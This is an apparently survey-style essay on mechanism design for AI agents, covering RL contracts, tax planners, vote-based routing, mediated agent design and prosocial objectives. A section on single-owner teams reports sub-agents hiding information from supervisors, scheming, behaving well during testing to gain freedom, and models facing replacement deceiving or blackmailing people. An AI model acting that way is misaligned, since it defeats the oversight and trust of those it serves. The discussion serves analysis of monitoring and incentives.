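Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a goldmine whose employer sees the gold but not the employee's effort. A good find brings the employer $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work leads to a good find two-thirds of the time, and shirking one-third of the time. On a fixed wage, set at zero in the model, the employee shirks and the employer can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, the employee works hard and the employer can expect about $1,433 after paying it. The bonus is worth an average of $67 to a hard worker and $33 to a shirker, so it works only if the extra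 effort costs the employee no more than the $33 difference.

The goldmine involves a single decision. AI agents usually make many, and each one changes what they can do later. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, such as the positions a delivery robot can be in
- a set of actions the agent can take in each state
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
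- a reward for each action in each state

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. A contract adds a payment to that reward. If someone (the principal) pays the agent τ for action a in state s, the agent gets r_agent(s, a) + τ and the principal gets r_principal(s, a) − τ. Because the payment is a transfer, it affects their joint welfare only by changing what the agent does.

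The principal still has to find out how much to pay. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proposes a method with two phases. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and chooses well afterwards. The smallest payment that makes the agent willing to take action a is

τ*(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ open to the agent. If the robot expects 10 from a fast, dirty route and 7 from a clean one, the principal must pay it 3 to go the clean way.

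In the first phase, the principal estimates these amounts without seeing inside the agent. It offers the same payment for a whole batch of episodes and observes how often the agent takes the clean route. If the agent usually does, the principal tries a lower payment, and if not, a higher one, halving the range each time. In the second phase, the principal learns which actions are worth paying for. If the clean route saves the principal 5, the principal pays 3 and the two are better off by 2 in total. If the route saves only 2, the principal won't pay, and paying would reduce their total because the agent would lose more than the principal gained. So a principal that maximises its own net reward also maximises their total.

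Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible welfare goes to zero as the episodes continue. The proof assumes that the agent's own average shortfall also goes to zero, whatever payments it faces, and that every state keeps recurring. The assumption about the agent is strong because it rules out an agent that turns down a payment of 3 in the first phase so that the principal will offer 5 in the second. An agent that knew how the method worked would have good reason to try this. The principal must also be able to see the action it is paying for, so the method doesn't help with the careless code reviewer.

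The paper's simulation doesn't test the two-phase method. An agent moves along a line and can go fast and pollute, go slowly, or take a costly detour that reduces the pollution. It mostly goes fast without payments, but a fixed subsidy for the detour lowers pollution and raises welfare. This supports the general case for payments, but Helou chose the subsidy in advance to cover the agent's cost, so the principal had nothing to learn.

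### Contracts that agents propose to each other

In Helou's model, one party pays and the other responds. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), the agents make the contracts themselves. This resembles the economist Ronald Coase's argument that parties who can bargain freely will deal with externalities on their own. But here a designer chooses which contracts the agents can propose and enforces the payments.

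The first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the contract, a player who defects pays 1.5 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| One player's reward | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

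Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice for each, so both get −1 and would therefore sign it. It works because it binds both players before they move, whereas a selfish player has no reason to hand over a voluntary gift once the other has cooperated.

Christoffersen and colleagues extend this to Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with several agents whose joint actions determine the next state and everyone's rewards. One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and any other agent can veto it. If none does, the contract moves reward between them according to what happens in the game. The agents can still choose any action.

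They prove that if the agents can see everything that matters and the range of contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proof works because the proposer offers the other agents just enough to make them accept and keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

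The result is efficient but can be very unfair, since the proposer gets all the gains. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the transfers, though this may reduce welfare. Letting several agents propose doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may then steer the game to get a better deal when someone else proposes, and total welfare can end up below the maximum. Other work proves that contracts can fall short for different reasons.

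They tested the idea in five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns them nothing. The contract pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents share the cost. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where there are more of them, so the contract fines an agent up to 10 for picking one where few are left. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars loses 100 at every step and each car loses 1, so the ambulance can pay the cars to let it through.

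Ordinary training worked well in the simplest games but failed in some of the harder ones, apparently because agents judged contracts before they had learned how to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the three complex games, agents trained this way nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions, and often much better. The controller was at a disadvantage because the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best without any contract. They hardly faced a dilemma, because the field was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

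In these experiments, a contract changes an agent's reward directly, so no agent can break it. The researchers also wrote the possible contracts by hand, so they already knew what was causing the trouble in each game, such as the river in one of them. Finding that cause is much of the design work, and they had done it before any agent proposed anything.

### A principal that learns what to pay for

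In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) have the principal learn when to pay. In each state of their basic model, the principal offers payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent picks an action the principal can't see (a "hidden action"). The outcome determines both the payment and the next state. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can reward the agent but not fine it.

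The algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds. If the game lasts T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds, because each round settles at least one more step, working backward from the last.

With perfect calculations this always works, but a learned contract may be slightly off. If the agent is almost indifferent between two actions, a payment that is slightly too small can change its choice. The remedy proposed in the paper, called nudging, is to pay a little extra as a safety margin. Without nudging, the principal came within 1–2% of the best result in randomly generated games with one agent.

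They then moved to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Selfish players therefore take any coin they can reach, even though taking the other player's coin earns the group 0.8 less than leaving it for its owner.

The principal learned to recommend an action to each player and to pay just enough to make the recommendation worth following, whatever the other player did. Total welfare, not counting the payments, matched that of fully cooperative players, and the payments came to just over 30% of it. When Ivanov and colleagues replaced the players with new ones trained from scratch, welfare stayed about the same, and the new players followed the recommendations in roughly 80–90% of states. A simpler scheme spent the same amount but paid players a constant share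 of the group's welfare. It did much worse because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

This is good evidence for learned, targeted payments, but the Coin Game experiment drops hidden action, since payments depend on what both players actually do. The money also comes from a benevolent outsider, so nobody in the game has to fund the 30%, whereas on Christoffersen and colleagues' river the agents who want apples pay for the cleaning. On a smaller grid, the principal needed nudging to perform well, so its success on the larger grid doesn't mean that designers can do without a margin.

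### Tax planners that learn

Taxes, which change everyone's incentives at once, were an early test of whether a program could learn good rules for a whole economy. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers and a simulated government together. Each worker learned to maximise its own utility after tax, while the government learned to set tax rates that balanced equality with productivity. This kind of two-level training is unstable because the workers have to learn again whenever the government changes the rates, and their new behaviour makes the government's past experience a worse guide.

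The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate on the next dollar earned at income z:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the weight society gives to an extra dollar for people earning more than z, a measures how quickly the number of earners falls as income rises above z, and e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the tax. If G = 0.2, a = 2 and e = 0.25, the rate is 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. If e doubles to 0.5, the rate drops to about 44%.

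The 2020 version reported a trade-off between equality and productivity that was 16% better than the baselines, which included the Saez formula. In an experiment with human participants, however, the learned policy did only about as well as the formula on this trade-off, but better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

*The AI Economist* (2021), a later version, reports that the method also recovers the theoretical optimum in simple economies where workers make one choice. This shows that the training can find the right answer in cases where it is known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives results for a more complex economy of four agents who gather materials, trade and build. There, the learned taxes beat a Saez schedule by 8% on income-weighted welfare and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. The survey cautions that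 the ranking depends on the welfare function, and that workers could respond only in ways the simulation allowed. If the simulation did not let workers move abroad, for example, the results would not account for people who leave to avoid a tax.

Later projects replaced these agents with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 simulated workers a biography, an income based on US census data and a view on taxes. Both the workers and the planner ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The planner repeatedly set a tax schedule, waited for the workers to adjust their hours, and revised the schedule based on the results. Longer tax years gave better results, because workers need time to respond before anybody can judge a rule. The planner reached 62% of the best known welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps.

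The language-model planner raised simulated welfare by 93% compared with current US tax rates, while a tax schedule found by a systematic Saez-style search raised it by 114%. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but in the results section Saez is ahead in both main comparisons. The search started from the planner's schedule, so part of its gain is due to the planner.

In the comparison that produced the 93% figure, a worker's utility falls by about half if the language model playing the worker reports dissatisfaction with its taxes. Some of the gain may therefore come from satisfying simulated workers whose opinions the researchers chose, so the figure is not a forecast for real taxpayers.

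Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its tax planner, also based on a language model, increased equality without much loss of productivity. So far, language models have made the simulated people more detailed, but they haven't clearly produced better rules than the older methods.

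### Routing tasks by vote

Taxes and contracts depend on someone knowing which agent should do what. In an open network, the agents may have to work this out among themselves. *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026) proposes a system in which agents vote on which of them should handle a user's request.

Each agent capable of a task has one vote. It can offer to do the work itself, or pass all the votes it holds to a neighbour, which can pass them on again. If a request has several parts, the system links the chosen agents into a route, and the route with the most votes gets the job. Agents that passed on a vote also get paid if the route would not have won without them. The total payment for each part rises with the ability of the agent that does it.

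Kesari and Kesari prove that an agent never loses by passing its vote to a neighbour that it believes to be more competent, whatever the others do. They tested the system on collections of exam questions and programming problems, where it did better than using the best single model for everything:

| Test | Best single model | AgentSociety | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) | 75.7% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
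| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 (15 subject areas) | 57.1% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench (software problems), weaker models with different strengths | 50.8% | 56.4% | 58.7% |

The gains are largest where the models are good at different things. Kesari and Kesari therefore used weaker models, because the strongest ones ranked almost identically on every subject. They also measured each model's competence on 30% of the questions and supplied the results to the system, so these scores show that the voting can select a good agent when it has accurate information, but not that agents would supply accurate information themselves.

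### Do language models report truthfully?

In AgentSociety's equilibrium, an agent that keeps its vote reports its true competence to the system. But an agent does best to tell its neighbours only as much as it takes to win their votes. In one example, an agent that revealed a competence of 0.7 attracted four votes and earned 0.2. When it revealed 0.8, it attracted nine votes but earned only 0.1, because it had given away information that made it valuable. The designers accept this understatement as part of how the system works.

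Kesari and Kesari also placed language models in the network among agents programmed to make the most profitable choice. GPT-4o-mini made the most profitable choice about its vote 46% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81% for GPT-5-mini. On a scale from 0 to 1, the competence that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported differed from the most profitable report by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the better models told their neighbours more than was in the models' own interest.

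These figures measure how well models pursue their own interest, not how honest they are. An agent can sometimes profit most by reporting more competence than it has, because it may be able to rely on a better neighbour. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may calculate better, which could make them more honest in a well-designed auction but less honest elsewhere.

None of this shows whether language models bid truthfully in a VCG auction, where bidding one's true value is the best strategy but the reason is not obvious. A model might bid below its value because much of what people write about bargaining advises them never to reveal what they would pay. In a simple experiment, researchers could give three models known values, vary how fully they explain the rules, and compare the bids with the values. They should then let two of the models talk to each other before bidding,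 since the example with the pair of slots suggests that the auction is most likely to fail when bidders communicate.

A platform could also rely less on what agents claim about themselves, for instance by giving them credit for what they have delivered before.

### Teams with a single owner

The agents discussed so far belong to different owners, but Rauba and colleagues argue that the same tools are necessary even if one company owns the whole system. They consider a supervisor agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their answers. People usually assume that sub-agents with the same owner have no reason to hide anything from the supervisor.

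They give two reasons to doubt it. The first is hidden information. A sub-agent sees documents and tool results that the supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor can't read its internal calculations. The sub-agent's explanation of what it did may not match how it reached its answer. The second is that the sub-agent's goals may differ from the owner's. They cite experiments in simulated settings in which models facing replacement deceived or blackmailed people.

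On this view, scheming by AI systems (pursuing a goal of their own while hiding it) is a familiar economic problem. If a sub-agent secretly works against its instructions, the problem is hidden action. If it behaves well during testing so that its owner will give it more freedom, the problem is hidden information, as when a seller conceals the faults of a used car.

An obvious objection is that the owner can save every message and tool call, which no employer can do with a human worker. Rauba and colleagues reply that checking everything would take so much effort that there would be little point in delegating. This is convincing for large tasks, but a supervisor can also check a random sample, and the owner can run the same sub-agent twice on the same task. Owners of AI agents can therefore monitor them much better than most employers in the economic models can monitor workers.

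The proposal is more persuasive about restricting what agents can do than about paying them. A bonus works only if the sub-agent acts to earn it, whereas blocking a sub-agent from deleting files or contacting the outside world works regardless of its goals. The proposal acknowledges that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to enter a contract, and leaves the design of such contracts to future research. It also defends the assumption that these agents maximise utility on the grounds that developers train them to optimise an objective. But the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment crowded onto one server when the other would have served them better, so a designer can't assume that models will respond to an incentive.

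Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, assumes that agents do respond to rewards and models an owner who chooses both the number of agents and how strongly to reward them for results. In this model, when conditions change, for instance because the work becomes riskier or more expensive, the owner should change the size of the team and leave the rewards alone. This would be convenient, since starting or stopping a few agents is easier than designing a new payment scheme.

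Ray also adds a supervisor agent that can measure the team's output more accurately if it makes more effort. Since the supervisor would prefer to make less effort, it needs an incentive too, so delegating the monitoring creates a second incentive problem. He finds that putting the best supervisors in charge of the best workers is efficient. The paper is purely theoretical, and its basic model assumes identical workers who care about money.

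But an owner can drop that last assumption and change what its agents want, which may be easier than finding a reward that works on the agents it has.

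## The view that the choice of which agents to deploy should be steered

Owners choosing which agents to deploy each have to consider what the others will deploy, so they are already playing a game before any agents interact. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a position paper published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Madmon and Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel argue that a mediator should steer this earlier game.

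In their model, each stakeholder i picks an agent design aᵢ, which consists of a model and its prompt, tools and training. The stakeholder then receives uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), its expected utility after all the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of its own agent.

Bargaining data from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) show that the best agent to deploy depends on the opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at responding to an opening offer. The best model to deploy against it was Mistral Large, which ranked only 11th of 13 at making the opening offer.

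### A tool that only one side wants

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's first example, two stakeholders send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second stakeholder can add a tool that looks up market prices. The table gives their utilities after costs.

| First stakeholder's choice | Second stakeholder's choice | First's utility | Second's utility | Total |
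|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Strong | Cheap | 3.41 | 4.81 | 8.22 |
| Strong | Strong with tool | 2.82 | 4.64 | 7.46 |
| Strong | Cheap with tool | 2.51 | 5.04 | 7.55 |
| Cheap | Strong | 4.84 | 2.24 | 7.08 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Cheap | Strong with tool | 4.05 | 2.36 | 6.41 |
| Cheap | Cheap with tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

The first stakeholder does better with the cheap model whatever the second does, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would be better off if they used strong models without the tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23.

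When both models are cheap, the tool adds 0.24 to the value of the contract but costs 0.91, a net loss of 0.67. The second stakeholder still wants it because it raises their share from 45% to 53%. This is worth 0.96 to them, which leaves a gain of 0.05 after the cost. The first stakeholder loses 0.72.

By Madmon and Tennenholtz's own measure, the sum of utilities, the best combination is two cheap models and no tool, at 8.47, although they call the pair of strong models the efficient configuration. The cheap models do well without the tool, which is the source of the problem.

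### Banning the tool or charging for it

The simplest form of mediation is to restrict the options. If the platform bans the tool, both stakeholders still choose cheap models, and the first gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second stakeholder loses 0.05. If the first paid the second 0.10, they would get 4.52 and 3.95, both more than before the ban.

A surcharge of 0.10 on the tool would work as well as the ban, because the second stakeholder would then get 3.80 with the tool and 3.85 without it. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat a ban as the extreme case of such a charge. The surcharge seems better if some stakeholders have a good use for the tool, since they could still pay to use it. Either way, the platform has to control access to the tool, and Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that forbidding legitimate tools may stifle innovation or encourage people to get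 around the rules.

### A promise that costs nothing to keep

Offering payments can also work even if nobody ends up receiving one. Suppose two owners must each choose a format for their negotiation agents, either free-form language or structured messages. The first has a powerful model and prefers language. The second prefers structure because its weaker model makes long texts expensive to process. If both choose the same format, the owner who prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, their agents can't work together and each owner gets −2.

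Both matching choices are equilibria with a total of 8. In a third equilibrium, each owner picks its favourite format with probability 7/12. The formats then clash 51% of the time, and the expected total drops to about 1.8.

To prevent this, the platform promises a bonus of 8 to any owner that chooses language when the other chooses structure. The first owner now does better with language whatever the second does, getting 5 instead of −2 if the second chooses language and 6 instead of 3 if it chooses structure. The second owner also does better with language, getting 3 instead of −2 if the first chooses language and 6 instead of 5 if it chooses structure. Both therefore choose language, and the platform never pays the bonus.

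In the December 2025 version, only the first owner was promised a bonus of 6, so the second had to work out what the first would do. In the revised version, neither owner has to predict the other. This is an improvement, because the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment anticipated one another badly.

The promise costs the platform nothing only if no owner makes a mistake. If each owner picked the wrong format 5% of the time, the platform would owe a bonus in 9.5% of cases, at an average cost of 0.76 per negotiation. But the owners can't profit by staging a mismatch, because even with the bonus they would share only 4 instead of 8.

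Free promises of this kind also work only if the target is already an equilibrium. In the contract example, using no tool isn't an equilibrium, so a platform that wanted the second stakeholder to leave the tool off would have to pay at least 0.05 every time. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a similar difference between games. In its experiments, a planning agent learned to reward and punish other learning agents so that they cooperated. In some games the agents kept cooperating after the planner was switched off, while in others the planner had to keep intervening, though less and less often.

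### A recommendation that both sides want to follow

The promised bonus gets both owners to choose language, which favours the first owner. A platform that wants to treat them equally can toss a coin and recommend language to both on heads or structure to both on tails. Each owner then gets 4 on average, and the total is still 8.

Neither owner has a reason to ignore the recommendation. An owner told to use language knows the other has been told the same, so switching to structure would leave it with −2. Economists call this a correlated equilibrium, and a platform can compute the best one quickly even when there are many options. In more complicated games, the platform tells each party only its own recommendation, because a party that knew the others' recommendations might want to ignore its own.

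### Telling people less than the platform knows

A mediator can also change behaviour by controlling information. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, several owners each choose a setting for their agent, such as how adventurous its answers should be. The user's ideal setting, θ, comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only the platform knows θ. An owner that chooses aᵢ loses ½(aᵢ − θ)², so without information about θ, they all choose 0.

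If the platform revealed θ, every owner would choose it and lose nothing. But the platform also wants the agents to differ from one another, for instance because future users may want something else. It therefore recommends

aᵢ = cθ + noiseᵢ, where c = 1/(2ρ) + 1/(2N)

Here N is the number of owners and ρ is the weight the platform puts on diversity. The noise terms sum to zero across the owners, so they spread the agents out without changing the average.

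With two owners and ρ = 1, c is 0.75. If θ is 1 and the noise is 0.4, the platform recommends 1.15 to one owner and 0.35 to the other. Both follow the recommendation because the platform chooses the amount of noise so that each owner's best guess of θ is the number that owner receives.

An owner loses 0.5 on average with no information, 0.125 with these recommendations and nothing if the platform publishes θ. So if welfare is the sum of the owners' utilities, the platform should publish θ. Withholding it makes sense only if diversity benefits someone else enough to make up for the owners' losses, and the platform decides how much that benefit counts.

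### A manager that decides what each agent hears

In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of control on agents that were already deployed. They placed 20 agents running on Llama 3 70B in a random network and had neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma 20 times. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

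A manager agent, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise everyone's total points, could not change the points or give orders. After the first round, it could only choose which of three things to tell each agent:

- what the agent and its partner did last time
- the same, plus how often each of them had cooperated in the past
- what they did last time, plus how often the agent and its neighbours as a group had cooperated

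The researchers compared the manager with giving every agent the same kind of information throughout.

| What the agents were told | Average cooperation | Cooperation in the last round | Average points per pair (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the manager | 88% | 100% | 5.59 |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's record | 76% | 88% | 5.16 |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% | 4.64 |
| Last moves and the partner's record | 11% | 4% | 2.51 |

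More information did not always help. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents forgive less when they can see a partner's whole record. Information about their neighbours can make them forgive more. After both sides defected, an agent that had often cooperated in the past always cooperated again if told that its neighbours often cooperated, but never if told that they rarely did.

The manager clearly does better than the worst fixed policy, but its lead over the best one is smaller and comes from only ten runs with one model. The researchers also adjusted the prompts until they judged the agents' responses to information reasonable. Adding one sentence to the opening prompt, asking the agent to act as if it were taking part, raised the rate of first-move cooperation from almost zero to about half. An agent that kept its own records or exchanged information with its neighbours would also be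 harder to manage in this way. Other experiments address the separate question of how much traders in a market should know about each other.

### Bargaining between 13 models

Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply mediation to the GLEE data. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 language models to bargain for them. The two models take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. In most of the games, delay makes the money worth less to at least one player. The payoffs for each pair of models are averages over many bargaining situations, which differ in how patient the players are and what they know about each other.

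In the only equilibrium without mediation, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a reported welfare of about 0.073. Madmon and Tennenholtz try two ways to raise welfare.

First, the platform allows only Gemini models. This raises welfare by about 11%, but only after they exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash by hand. If Flash stays available, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides use it and welfare is lower than with no restriction. They call Flash outdated, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Alice uses in the equilibrium they keep, is also from 2024. Knowing which model to remove required studying the payoffs, so a platform that simply limited its customers to one supplier's models could lower welfare. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that promised payments could instead steer both sides away from the bad equilibrium.

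The other approach combines recommendations with vouchers. The platform draws a pair of models from a lottery, recommends one to each side, and gives out vouchers only if both sides follow the recommendations. The best lottery uses only five pairs, one of which it draws 65% of the time. Nearly all the voucher money goes to Alice for accepting the model recommended to her in that pair. The published solution attaches Bob's two tiny vouchers to pairs that the platform never recommends, but attaching them to recommended pairs would cost the same.

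This raises welfare by about 30%, to 0.0952. The vouchers cost 0.0073, and subtracting that leaves 0.0880, a gain of about 20%. Arguably the cost shouldn't be subtracted, because vouchers are transfers, but somebody has to fund them.

The percentages make the gains look much larger than they are. GLEE's chart reports each payoff relative to the mean outcome, so 0.073 is how far the two sides were above average and not what they received. Moving the zero point would change every percentage without changing anybody's money. The units appear to be fractions of the sum being divided. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, work through a case from the same data in which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. If so, the gains on a $1,000 deal are roughly:

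- $8 from allowing only the selected Gemini models
- $22 from recommendations and vouchers
- $15 from the same scheme after paying for the vouchers

GLEE's margin of error for a single model's average result is about $6 or $7 on this scale, and the results for individual pairs are based on far fewer games, so the $8 gain could easily be noise. The voucher scheme is more likely to have a real effect, but the lottery is tuned and evaluated on the same estimates, which tends to exaggerate its benefit.

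All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the pairs the lottery recommends are of little use to anyone deploying agents now. The method would still work on new data, although the size of the gain might be very different. In this game, only delay or failure to agree can reduce welfare, so if newer models settle sooner, a mediator would have less to improve. The case study also covers less than the theory. GLEE used fixed prompts, and the payoffs leave out the cost of running each model, so owners could not face the contract example's choice between expensive models, cheap ones and tools.

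### When somebody releases a new model

A platform must revisit this problem as new models arrive. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used the GLEE data to simulate more than 50,000 model releases, adding one of the 13 models to every possible smaller set. After each one, a regulator chose the rules again, such as whether agents could send messages, to maximise either fairness or efficiency. The old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases.

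Releasing a model can change what each side gets even if nobody uses it. In one case, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50, which is almost perfectly fair. If the rules stayed the same after Gemini 1.5 Pro became available, Alice would use it and fairness would drop from 1.000 to 0.976. So the regulator switches to rules under which each side knows how patient the other is, which keeps fairness at 0.990. Neither side chooses the new model under these rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. The researchers call this a "Poisoned Apple". Such cases make up to about three in ten of the releases that help one side and hurt the other, depending on the game and the regulator's goal.

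Letting the regulator ban a model makes such cases more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that wants fairness, the rate rises from 25.0% to 40.6% with one ban allowed, though it eventually falls again if the regulator can ban many models. A release can then change both the rules and the list of banned models, which gives it more ways to shift money from one side to the other. The power to ban does not lead to worse outcomes by the regulator's own standard, since the regulator can always ban nothing.

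These results are calculated from recorded games and don't include a developer who releases a model to exploit the effect. Such a developer would need to know a great deal about the regulator and the other models. Still, the effect complicates the proposal to restrict options, because the mediator would have to redo its analysis every time a model is released.

### Does the market need help, and who pays for it?

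Madmon and Tennenholtz respond to two objections. The first is that markets of agents will correct themselves as owners adapt, while a mediator may stifle innovation or make the outcome less efficient. They accept that some interactions need no mediation and that it can do harm. They answer that researchers should learn to recognise the situations that justify it, such as those where one side has much more information, power or computing capacity. They also want mediators to explain their decisions. This is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. They don't yet have a test for when a platform should step in, and the contract example shows that the decision can depend on a small difference, since the second stakeholder's only reason for using the tool is a gain of 0.05.

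The second objection is that mediation redistributes welfare. A stakeholder who was doing well may lose, and so may outsiders, such as a company whose tool the mediator discourages. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that the designer can build these concerns into the model by requiring that nobody ends up worse off, penalising large individual losses, or counting the tool's supplier as one of the players.

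Their own ban on the price tool fails the first of these requirements unless the first stakeholder compensates the second. They describe the tool's cost of 0.91 as computing and engineering expenses, in which case the whole amount is a loss. But if the second stakeholder buys the tool from a supplier, part of the 0.91 may be the supplier's profit. If that profit exceeds 0.67, the two stakeholders and the supplier are together better off with the tool than without it, which would overturn the ban.

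## The view that the agents themselves should care about others' welfare

Fees, auctions, contracts and mediators change the situation agents face but leave the agents selfish. Developers decide what an AI agent tries to achieve, so they could also make it prosocial by including others' welfare in its objective. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that agents have to be prosocial as well, because rules alone cannot always produce the best outcome.

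### Two formulas for a prosocial objective

Huang and colleagues add a multiple of total welfare to the agent's own utility:

Vᵢ = uᵢ + λW, with λ ≥ 0

W is the sum of everyone's utilities, including the agent's own, so the agent gives its own utility a weight of 1 + λ and everyone else's a weight of λ. The agent is selfish if λ is 0, and counts another party's loss half as much as its own if λ is 1.

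Mumcu and Yilmaz instead mix the agent's own utility with the average utility of all n agents:

Uᵢ = (1 − m)uᵢ + mW/n, with m between 0 and 1

They also call their weight λ, but it is written as m here to avoid confusion. The two formulas describe the same preferences on different scales, since a weight of m in the mix has the same effect as λ = m / (n(1 − m)) in the sum.

The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of contracts shows how large λ has to be. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Adding λW gives each player this objective:

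| One player's objective | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 − 2λ | −3 − 3λ |
| Defect | −3λ | −2 − 4λ |

Cooperating is better in both columns once λ exceeds 1, or equivalently once m exceeds 2/3 in the mix. A player that defects gains 1 and makes the other lose 2, so a player that gives the other's losses more than half the weight of its own will cooperate without any contract.

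A moderate λ also helps the ten agents with the shared tool. With λ = 1, seven of them end up using the tool and the total time is 82 minutes, compared with 100 for selfish agents and a minimum possible total of 80. The seventh user leaves only if λ is above 2, because leaving adds 4 minutes to its own time and reduces the group's total by only 2.

### How much weight prevents overload

Mumcu and Yilmaz calculate the necessary weight for their five agents that draw on a resource of limited capacity. Once use reaches capacity, taking another unit brings an agent a net gain of 0.68 (1 minus its 0.32 share of the damage) and lowers the group's average by 0.12. The agent stops wanting more when

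(1 − m) × 0.68 ≤ m × 0.12

which requires m to be at least 0.85. For n agents and damage of β per unit, the threshold is

m* = (n − β) / (n − 1)

If the damage rises from 1.6 to 3, the threshold for five agents falls to 0.5, because each agent already bears a larger loss from the damage. With 100 agents and damage of 1.6, the threshold rises to 0.994, mostly because welfare is divided by n. This doesn't require near-perfect selflessness, since an agent at the threshold for damage of 1.6 counts another agent's loss at 53% of its own in a group of five, and at no more than 62.5% in a group of any size.

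In simulations with five small language models, the group overloaded the resource less often as m rose, with the sharpest improvements near m = 0.85. When Mumcu and Yilmaz raised the damage to 3 for one of the models, overload stopped at about m = 0.5. However, the language models only proposed how much to take, and a formula scored the proposals and picked one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model would act this way if told to care about the group. The formula also left each agent's own share of the damage out of that agent's private score and put the private and group scores on separate scales, so the exact switching point depended partly on those scales.

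An agent also needs a reasonable estimate of what the others will do. Here each agent based its estimate on the others' past demand, and Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that noisy or late information could weaken the effect. They suggest giving more social weight to agents that can do more damage, such as those that can write to a database.

### What a contract cannot see

A developer has less reason to build prosocial agents if a fee or contract can achieve the same result. Huang and colleagues answer with the economic theory of incomplete contracts. They sort all possible situations into groups, and a contract can set only one rule for each group, even if the best actions differ within it. There are many possible reasons why a contract can't separate the situations in a group. Both parties may know a fact that neither can prove in court, or a situation may be too unlikely to justify writing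 a clause or too complex to describe. Enforcement may cost too much, and the parties may also leave terms vague on purpose.

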